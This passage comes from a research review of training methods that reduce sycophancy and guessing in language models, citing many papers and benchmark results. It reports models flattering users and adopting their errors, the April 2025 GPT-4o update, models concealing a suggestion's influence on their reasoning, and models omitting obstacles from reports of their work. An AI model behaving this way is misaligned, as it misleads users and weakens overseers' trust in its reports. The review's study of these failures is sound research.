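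The reward was higher for correction on most prompts, so preference training need not increase sycophancy in every case. But in the one pair of models the team compared, the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the simple example above, setting λ equal to Δ cancels the bias exactly. They proved that the right penalty stops agreement from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it by training a model. The correction also requires a program that can tell when an answer endorses a belief and when that belief is false, and the model could learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Sycophancy that was present before preference training would remain.

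### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that was clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

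The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had begun to reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

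The case fits Shapira and colleagues' account but doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the fault it described was more about flattery and emotional validation than false answers to factual questions.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

In the Meta project *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how much of the problem comes from human raters. They graded how agreeable the responses were in three human preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted. Community Alignment drew on annotators in five countries and aimed for a range of values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable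 response than the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User's factual claim is valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User's moral or personal claim is contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| User's moral or personal claim is invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is true on average, but in Chatbot Arena the largest gap they list is for invalid claims. A weak average preference is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, since training can exploit a bias that exists on only some prompts. A reward model trained on many examples in which the user is right may also learn to reward agreement in general.

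Training with an automated judge can also make a model more likely to agree with users who are wrong. In one experiment, Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO with these rubrics, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for rubrics favouring the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect is small, even though the values were chosen as likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, agreement moved in both directions.

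The largest effect came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, which involved no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Separating pressure from evidence

Rewarding a model for giving the same answer before and after an objection also rewards it for keeping a wrong answer. If the model dates a treaty to 1912 and the user pastes in the signed page, dated 1921, the model would get the full reward for insisting on 1912. Rewarding a correct final answer avoids this only if some of the users in training are right. If every objection is mistaken, the model can get the maximum reward by ignoring all of them.

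Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to teach a model to distinguish pressure from evidence by varying the two separately. They define pressure as a social cue without evidence, such as "As a Nobel laureate, I can tell you...". For each of 800 questions in maths, physics, politics and matters of opinion, they wrote two short texts supporting opposite positions. The model first answers the question once with each text, without pressure, to produce two reference answers. In training, a simulated user then pushes one of the positions at three levels of authority, and each level is paired with each text.

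One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The user always says yes. If the text describes a successful trial in Finland, the reference answer is yes, and the model should agree with the user. If the text describes high costs and reduced work, the reference answer is no, and the model should disagree, even if the user is eminent. Because the reference answer depends on the evidence, a model that always held one position would lose reward in half the cases.

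The reward combines five terms. A small language model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | How little the answer contradicts the reference |
| Context fidelity | How strongly the reference implies the answer |
| Position consistency | Implication minus contradiction, only when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | Hedging phrases, plus how closely the answer matches the user's opinion |
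| Factual correctness | The same formula as context fidelity, added for maths and physics |

The third term is needed because a vague answer contradicts nothing and would otherwise score well on the first term. The agreement penalty, however, applies even when the evidence supports the user. In those cases, agreeing openly earns more than an evasive answer without hedging phrases only if the penalty's weight is less than the combined weights of context fidelity and factual correctness.

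"Factual correctness" is also a misleading name, because this reward term compares the answer with the model's own reference instead of a verified answer key. If a text supports a false claim about physics, the reward favours an answer that follows the text. The method teaches a model to give documents more weight than a user's status, but it doesn't teach the model to judge between conflicting documents.

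Training began with supervised learning on the reference answers, followed by GRPO. Mohsin and colleagues tested five models on SycophancyEval, whose questions include forms of pressure absent from the models' training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after training.

| | User suggests a wrong answer | User asks "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 55.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
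| Llama-3-8B | 78.1 → 61.2 | 4.7 → 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3 → 64.1 | 6.2 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 → 53.1 | 1.8 → 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.8 → 58.9 | 3.1 → 0.9 |

All five models improved by about 16 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, but each still accepted it more than half the time. Some of the figures may be unreliable. Each test had 200 questions, so every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point unless the team averaged several runs or dropped some answers, but only Llama-3.1's rates are. Another table in the paper gives the trained Llama-3.1 identical scores on factual and opinion questions, which looks like a copying error.

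Removing one reward term at a time mostly worsened only the measure that term targeted, so the terms seem to train separate behaviors. The supervised stage was harmful by itself. Under the strongest pressure, Llama-3.1 kept its position on factual questions 95.3% of the time before training, 80.9% after the supervised stage and 97.1% after GRPO, so much of GRPO's gain on these questions came from reversing the supervised stage's loss.

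### Rewarding steps that reduce uncertainty

Beigi and colleagues suggest that models give in because they accept the user's claim without thinking it through. Their method, SMART, first searches for good chains of thought, then trains the model on them with reinforcement learning. At the start of each reasoning step, the search tries enough different first tokens to cover 90% of the model's probability. That may be a single token when the model is confident, so the search branches mainly where the model is unsure.

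Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer, and the whole chain earns 1 if the final answer is right. Suppose the model gives two answers equal probability, which is one bit of uncertainty. A step that raises one of them to 90% leaves 0.47 bits, so it earns 0.53 before rescaling. By this formula, a step that raised the user's wrong answer to 90% would earn the same amount, so only the reward for the final answer favors the correct one.

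The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. For the last column, the user tentatively suggested the right answer to questions that models had originally got wrong.

| | Truthful after a challenge | Truthful when the question contains a mistake | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user pressure | 57.8% | 56.7% | |
| Before training | 13.2% | 11.5% | |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 14.8% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
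| Supervised training to disagree | | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 45.2% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 59.6% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

After supervised training on examples of disagreement, the model over-corrected and rejected more than half of the valid corrections. The prompted model accepted most valid corrections, but it also accepted mistakes. SMART did well at both accepting valid corrections and rejecting mistakes, and it beat GRPO by at least ten points for all three trained models under both kinds of pressure. The chains of thought don't explain the whole gain, since supervised training on the same chains reached only 39.4% and 32.8% in the first two columns.

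The last column has no figure for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether SMART made Qwen more or less open to correction. Because the users in this test gave no reasons, the model could have accepted what they said out of deference as much as good judgment, though a model that only deferred would have done badly in the first two columns.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

SMART needs to know the right answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

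$$\text{reward} = \ln\frac{\text{share of the group giving this answer}}{\text{share the group predicted}} + \text{prediction score}$$

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the individual predictions. The prediction score is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In this version, the respondents are the 64 rollouts in a GRPO group.

Suppose a model is asked, in ten rollouts, whether Sydney is the capital of Australia after the user has said that it is. Seven rollouts answer "false" and three agree with the user. The rewards depend on what the rollouts predicted, assuming for simplicity that all ten made the same prediction.

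| Predicted share answering "true" | Reward for "false" | Reward for "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.25 | −0.59 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | +0.38 |

In the first row, honest answers are more common than predicted, so training reinforces them. In the last row, more rollouts follow the user than predicted, so training reinforces sycophancy. The method therefore depends on the predictions. In theory, it favors the honest answer because each respondent treats its own opinion as a clue to everyone else's. Those who lean toward "true" underestimate how many others will say "false", which makes "false" more common than predicted.

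Mytsyk and colleagues proved that honest answers earn more reward on average, under three assumptions. First, each rollout is modelled as a person who has a private opinion, drawn independently from the model's underlying belief, and tries to maximise the score. Second, one rollout's opinion carries information about the others'. Third, each rollout either reports its opinion or repeats the user's view, and the probability of each doesn't depend on what the opinion is. The result applies to very large groups of rollouts. It compares rewards and does not prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

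They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on 100 others, asking each with and without the user's opinion. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changed, was about 23% before training. The table compares the method with alternatives that all use correct answers. Compute is in units of 10¹⁷ operations.

| | Flip rate after training | Accuracy under pressure | Compute |
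|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 9.4 |
| GRPO with a correctness-only reward | 5% | +17 points | 6.9 |
| Supervised training on made-up user opinions | 1% | +22 points | 0.1 |
| SMART, rebuilt by the team | 17% | no change | 1.1, plus the search |

The truth serum reward did about as well as one based on correct answers, but the supervised method did slightly better with about one eightieth of the compute. The truth serum therefore makes sense only where correct answers are scarce. SMART's weak result is only partial evidence against it, because the rebuilt version differs from the original in several ways.

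On the same test, the truth serum did not reduce the flip rate of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. It reduced Phi-3's flip rate by nine points, but only at a checkpoint the team selected using the correct answers. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns, though a model that never varied its answer would also have done well on two of the three tests.

The theory doesn't fully explain the success on SmolLM3 either. Rewarding only the predictions cut the flip rate by 14 points, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. The method can also entrench mistakes, because the reward favours keeping an answer the model believes even when it is false. The flip rate also counts a switch from a wrong answer to the right one as sycophancy.

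### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training also doesn't require a set of correct answers. In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, then trained it to give the same response when the user had suggested a wrong answer. This is supervised learning on the model's own responses. A second version trains the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts.

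Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the first didn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on older responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less well and lowered accuracy. Like the truth serum, consistency training preserves the answer the model would have given without the user's remark, whether right or wrong. It also assumes that the remark is irrelevant, so including remarks that contain real evidence would teach the model to ignore that evidence.

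Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that training a model to copy its whole response to the plain question made it less likely to acknowledge a user's suggestion when the suggestion still swayed it. The response to the plain question never mentions the user's opinion, so training also discourages mentioning it. Someone reading the model's reasoning would then be less likely to notice the suggestion's influence.

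Their alternative uses GRPO and rewards only how often the model follows the suggestion. Let *p* be that rate with the suggestion present and *p*₀ the rate at which the model picks the same answer without it. A rollout earns

$$R = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the rollout gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, following the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and not following it earns +0.14. If *p* falls below *p*₀, the signs reverse, so the reward also discourages rejecting an answer just because the user proposed it.

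The new method made models less likely to follow suggestions under kinds of pressure absent from training. It worked as well as the older method in Llama-3.1-8B and better in GPT-OSS-20B, where the older method gave no average improvement. The models still mentioned the suggestion about as often as before, except that GPT-OSS-20B mentioned it less under the kind of pressure used in training. The new method needed only 64 training questions, but 256 rollouts for each.

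### Could a doubting user trigger abstention?

None of these experiments tested a model trained to abstain. Such a model might respond to "Are you sure?" with "I don't know", which is less harmful than adopting the user's error but still loses a correct answer.

Sometimes that would be reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right falls to

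$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

The model should still answer if its threshold is 50%, but abstain if the threshold is 75%. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection carries no information, and the chance that the answer is right stays at 80%. A model that states its confidence could tell the user that its confidence has dropped without withdrawing the answer.

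The ternary reward could teach the model to abstain too often when a user disagrees. Suppose that without an objection, six of eight rollouts are correct, one abstains and one is wrong. The abstention then has a negative advantage. If an unfounded objection leaves only two correct rollouts, with one abstention and five that adopt the user's error, the abstention's advantage becomes about +0.44. Correct answers still have the largest advantage, at +1.60, but training also reinforces abstaining on a question the model could answer. KARL's rule would prevent this because it penalises abstention whenever any rollout in the group is correct.

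Training against sycophancy can also discourage abstention. Mohsin and colleagues penalise hedging phrases and give no reward to responses shorter than 60 words, to stop the model from giving brief, evasive replies. A plain "I don't know" therefore earns no reward, even when the evidence is inconclusive. A test of both skills would have users object to right and wrong answers, with and without evidence, and count how many right answers the model keeps, replaces with the user's answer, or replaces with an abstention.

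## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and to deployed models

Most of the experiments so far trained a small model and tested it on questions much like its training questions. The table shows results for larger models or unfamiliar questions. The models trained on CRAG used the ternary reward of Wei and colleagues and had access to retrieved web pages. The BioASQ row shows results for KARL, by Gao and colleagues. The PopQA and GPQA rows show results for the binary retrieval-augmented reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, and the last row comes from Jha and colleagues, with an abstention reward of 0.3. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training. Some figures are calculated from others by subtraction.

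| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Judge | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | CRAG | CRAG | Llama 70B | 47.0 → 48.9 | 7.9 → 29.6 | 45.1 → 21.5 |
| Llama 8B | CRAG | CRAG | Llama 70B | 48.8 → 56.6 | 7.7 → 24.0 | 43.5 → 19.4 |
| Qwen 32B | CRAG | CRAG | Llama 70B | 56.2 → 58.2 | 16.7 → 23.6 | 27.1 → 18.2 |
| Llama 70B | CRAG | CRAG | Llama 70B | 58.5 → 57.9 | 15.1 → 24.8 | 26.4 → 17.3 |
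| Llama 8B | CRAG | HotpotQA | Llama 70B | 44.6 → 52.3 | 6.4 → 32.8 | 49.0 → 14.9 |
| Llama 8B | CRAG | MuSiQue | Llama 70B | 12.5 → 15.0 | 14.5 → 69.1 | 73.0 → 15.9 |
| Llama 8B | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ | Language model | 55.8 → 57.7 | 0.3 → 32.8 | 43.9 → 9.5 |
| Qwen 8B | Chatbot prompts | PopQA | GPT-4.1 | 20 → 18 | 8 → 55 | 71 → 27 |
| Qwen 8B | Chatbot prompts | GPQA | Exact match | 49 → 44 | 1 → 28 | 50 → 28 |
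| Qwen 4B | MedMCQA | MedMCQA | Answer key | 65 → 48 | 7 → 41 | 27 → 10 |

In the second row, wrong answers fell by 24.1 percentage points. Since every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, the other two categories must have grown by the same total. Correct answers rose by 7.8 points and abstentions by 16.3, so about a third of the fall came from new correct answers and two thirds from new abstentions. (These are net changes. Some questions may have moved from correct to abstained while others moved from wrong to correct.)

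No other row has as large a share of new correct answers. On BioASQ, abstentions account for 94% of the fall in errors. In the Llama 70B row and the last three rows, abstentions rose by more than errors fell, because correct answers also became rarer.

### Larger models, other judges and other skills

Errors fell by 24 points in the 8B Llama but by about 9 in the 32B and 70B models. The larger models guessed less to begin with, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that training worked less well on them. The guess rate, wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, fell from 85% to 45% for the 8B model and from 64% to 41% for the 70B model. All four models trained and tested on CRAG ended up between 41% and 45%.

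Wei and colleagues also compared the trained 70B model with GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 on four question sets. By their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, it beat o3 on one set and GPT-5 on none, although they write that it matches or surpasses them on several. On average, it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%) but also fewer correct ones (50.9% against 65.1%).

The choice of judge made little difference. After training, the 8B model's wrong-answer rate on CRAG was 19.4% when graded by Llama 70B, 20.2% by Qwen 72B and 18.2% by Gemma 27B. It fell by 24 or 25 points under every judge. But all three presumably worked from the same reference answers, so any mistakes in those answers would affect all three. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one model to check responses in training and a different one, or none, in the tests on short questions.

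The training method mattered more. Wei and colleagues also tried preference training on a fixed set of answer pairs, which left the 8B model's wrong-answer rate on CRAG at 43.7%. Repeating the training with new pairs lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but in the fourth round the rate rose to 33.9% and accuracy fell by almost five points. Only GRPO, which scores fresh answers throughout training, reached 19.4%.

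Abstention carried over well to other factual questions. On MuSiQue, where the untrained 8B model got only one question in eight right, the trained model abstained on more than two thirds. It still answered nearly all the school maths problems, so it had not learned to decline everything unfamiliar. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks, from open-ended chat to short factual questions. Their abstract reports "44.4% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA, but the share of incorrect answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, which is a 62% reduction.

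Stated confidence has transferred less well, both for RLCR and for Wu and colleagues' maths-trained model.

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the widest check for side effects among these projects, using ten general tests. The 8B model's score for following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 85.2, while its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 62.4 to 66.4. These changes are small, as is the 4B model's drop from 60.9 to 58.5 on the same reasoning tasks.

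In each of these experiments, training for abstention came last, whereas a company might go on to train the same model on mathematics, code and tool use with rewards based only on correctness. Such training lowered abstention in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues, so the gains might not survive it. To find out, researchers would have to train for abstention first and other skills afterwards, or mix the two.

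### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

Outsiders can't rerun a commercial model's training, but they can test the finished model. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the company scales the total from −100 to 100. As with the ternary reward, which uses the same scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three of the models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

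The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the guess rate, with partial answers counted as not correct.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AA-Omniscience question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, so it is unlikely that many models did well by memorising published questions.

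The next table shows guess rates on the new version. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for the Gemini models at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the medium-effort figure comes from the test's own page. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

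| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A high guess rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best total score on the test, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions, or one in eight, incorrectly, and gives partial answers or abstains on the remaining 9%. Its guess rate is therefore about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

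A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the test's page, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues anticipated this with the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can easily say so, but one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

### Why the gaps do not identify the training

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are about equally capable overall, with scores of 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' combined index of nine tests. But one guesses on 11% of the questions it can't answer correctly, and the other on 50%. So a company can build a leading model that seldom guesses.

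The comparison can't show how Google achieved this, because the two models come from different companies and may differ in size, pretraining data, rewards and hidden instructions. Even the same model can behave differently at another setting, as Carbon's rise from 4% to 11% with more reasoning suggests. That fits Yin and colleagues' finding that switching on reasoning made Qwen3 models invent tools more often.

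A model can also get a low guess rate by abstaining on questions it could have answered. A model with 50% accuracy and a 4% guess rate answers 2% of questions wrongly and doesn't fully answer the other 48%. Its guess rate would be the same whether it could have answered none of those 48% correctly or half of them. Requiring Gemini to answer every question, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did with their model, would show how well it chooses when to abstain. To find out which part of the training is responsible, Google would need to compare two copies whose training differs in only one reward, as Wei and colleagues did with much smaller models.

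### Changes from one version to the next

Successive models from one company have more in common, and some have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the combined index partly to fewer hallucinations.

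Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily. Franzen (2026) points out in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon, which Google released a month earlier. OpenAI's measured rate rose from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the questions changed between the two measurements, so it is less clear whether the newer model is worse.

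Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because the combined index gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose "avoiding hallucination" is scored as 100% minus the guess rate. Take a model that answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest. If it starts guessing on one more question in every hundred, with probability *p* of being right, its higher accuracy adds 0.1*p* points to the index. Its guess rate also rises by about 2(1 − *p*) percentage points, which lowers the index by 0.1(1 − *p*). Guessing therefore raises the index only if *p* is above 50%. For a model with 80% accuracy, the threshold is about 71%. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted from mainstream scoreboards, although it applies to only one of the nine tests.

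### What the companies report

Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later that day, OpenAI changed the rate to 2% and lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get. The revision increased the apparent reduction in hallucination from 66% to 79%. These rates are so far below the 51% and 92% on AA-Omniscience that OpenAI must have measured something else, and its test may have included many questions the models find easy.

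OpenAI's earlier comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini has a different limitation, because Kalai and colleagues don't say which training change made the newer model abstain so much more often.

A model can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

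Artificial Analysis found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software projects because it was more likely to omit key facts. A test such as AA-Omniscience would miss failures like these, because it has only factual questions and never requires the model to describe its own work. For the same reason, scores on such a test are weak evidence about sycophancy, which appears when a user objects or suggests an answer.

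Some newer tests do check longer work for false statements. Artificial Analysis runs one on 120 legal tasks, in which three judges grade each document and check it against the source files. A document with a material hallucination earns nothing, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring resembles the all-or-nothing rewards for long answers, and the test would be a better guide to whether those rewards help in professional use.

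### How many correct answers caution costs

A company can always lower a model's guess rate by making it abstain more often. How many correct answers are lost depends on how well the model separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models do this imperfectly and may always do so. They think most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts, and little from making them more aware of what they don't know.

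In a review of published AUROC scores, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, most scores on realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. In one project, confidence based on how far repeated answers agree in meaning averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72.

In one simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 answers 100 questions, 75 correctly and 25 wrongly. To cut the wrong answers to 5, it has to withhold 39 of its 75 correct answers (52%), which leaves 36 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 abstentions. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

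Correct answers increased in six of the ten rows of the comparison table, even though abstaining loses some, because reinforcement learning also improved the answers themselves. A fairer comparison is with a version of the model that nearly always answers. For PopQA and GPQA, this is the same trained model with a prompt that requires an answer. For the other experiments, it is a model trained on the same questions with neither a reward for abstaining nor a penalty that favours it. The maths and medical exam rows come from Mohamadi and colleagues, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

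| | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen 4B | 1% | 45% |
| CRAG with retrieval, Llama 8B | 6% | 51% |
| GPQA, Qwen 8B | 9% | 45% |
| PopQA, Qwen 8B | 13% | 66% |
| BioASQ, Llama 8B | 13% | 72% |
| Four question sets without retrieval, Llama 8B | 16% | 68% |
| NaturalQuestions, Llama 8B | 24% | 62% |
| Four question sets without retrieval, Qwen 7B | 35% | 82% |
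| Medical exam, Qwen 1.7B | 36% | 56% |
| Simulation, AUROC of 0.71 | 52% | 80% |

Every model lost correct answers, as Yona and colleagues would expect. The losses were mostly smaller than in their main example, partly because most of the models removed a smaller share of their errors. Qwen 7B without retrieval removed about the same share as the simulated model and lost 35% of its correct answers. The simulation gives losses of 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and 52% at 0.71, so the experiments fit its range but not the more pessimistic end. Most rows compare separate training runs, so small differences mean little.

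The number of correct answers lost to abstention also depends on how many the model gave before. Qwen 8B lost 13% of its correct answers on PopQA, but this was fewer than three per hundred questions because it had answered so few correctly. The same proportional loss would be about ten per hundred for Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience. Developers whose models answer the most questions correctly therefore have the most to lose from abstention, though they also have fewer errors to remove.

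Scores can exceed the range of 0.70 to 0.85. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached 0.86 on TriviaQA, and Wu and colleagues reached 0.90 on hard maths. But Wu and colleagues' model reached only 0.70 on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, and no score on factual questions in these experiments comes near 0.95.

The recent change in OpenAI's models fits poorly with the claim that progress comes mostly from added knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was only four points higher than its predecessor's, while its guess rate was 41 points lower. But the model may have reached these results by requiring more confidence before it answers, with its added knowledge making up for the correct answers it now withholds. In that case, it need not have become better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers plot correct answers against errors across all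 confidence thresholds and compare methods at the same error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues came close to this when they compared TruthRL with a separate filter.

### Hedging as an alternative

Yona and colleagues propose avoiding the trade-off by having the model answer and include its confidence in the answer. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all of them would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 correct answers. Giving all 100 with a suitable hedge keeps the correct answers and warns the user that some may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors as hallucinations, and they want the hedge to match the model's internal uncertainty, which is also the aim of RLMF.

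That still leaves consistent errors. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. Under their definition, a developer can report fewer hallucinations even if the number of false answers hasn't fallen, so developers who adopt it should publish both numbers.

Yona and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on confessions as evidence of the difficulty. Models in that work learned to admit deliberate rule-breaking, but this did not carry over to admitting hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

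Yona and colleagues argue that an agent with search tools still needs to judge its own uncertainty, because it must decide when to search and what to believe when a document contradicts its memory. An agent that can't judge this will search for facts it already knows or fail to search when it should. The *DRNOISE* agents failed at deciding what to believe when they accepted a single false document and stopped searching.

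### Whether users accept abstention

Companies may hesitate to deploy a cautious model if they think people will stop using it. Yona and colleagues answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that their proposal doesn't apply to creative writing, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without getting in the way. This is a reasonable design argument, but they offer no data on how users behave.

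The experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether the gains carry over. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' project, replies became shorter after training, while the share of AlpacaEval comparisons they won barely changed (59.4% before, 59.3% after). A language model judged those comparisons, and few of AlpacaEval's general requests would call for an "I don't know". The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a warning against relying on early testers' approval, since the people who tried it before release liked it, but OpenAI soon had to withdraw it.

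User ratings may also favour guessing, because people always notice an abstention but often miss a false answer. On CRAG, Llama 8B trained with the binary reward gave 39.5% wrong answers and almost never abstained. With the ternary reward, it gave 19.4% wrong answers and abstained on 24% of questions. If users notice one error in four, they would notice about 10 failures per 100 questions from the first model and about 29 from the second. The second would seem nearly three times as unhelpful, even though it misleads people half as often. Rewarding a model for high user ratings could therefore undo training for abstention.

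Public usage could not have settled the question when the Gemini 4 models came out, because Google at first offered Argon and Carbon, the leading models with the lowest guess rates, only to selected users. A company could test it directly by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model that differ only in how readily they abstain. It would need to record how many people in each group keep using the model and how often they act on a false answer, since satisfaction scores alone would miss errors users didn't notice.
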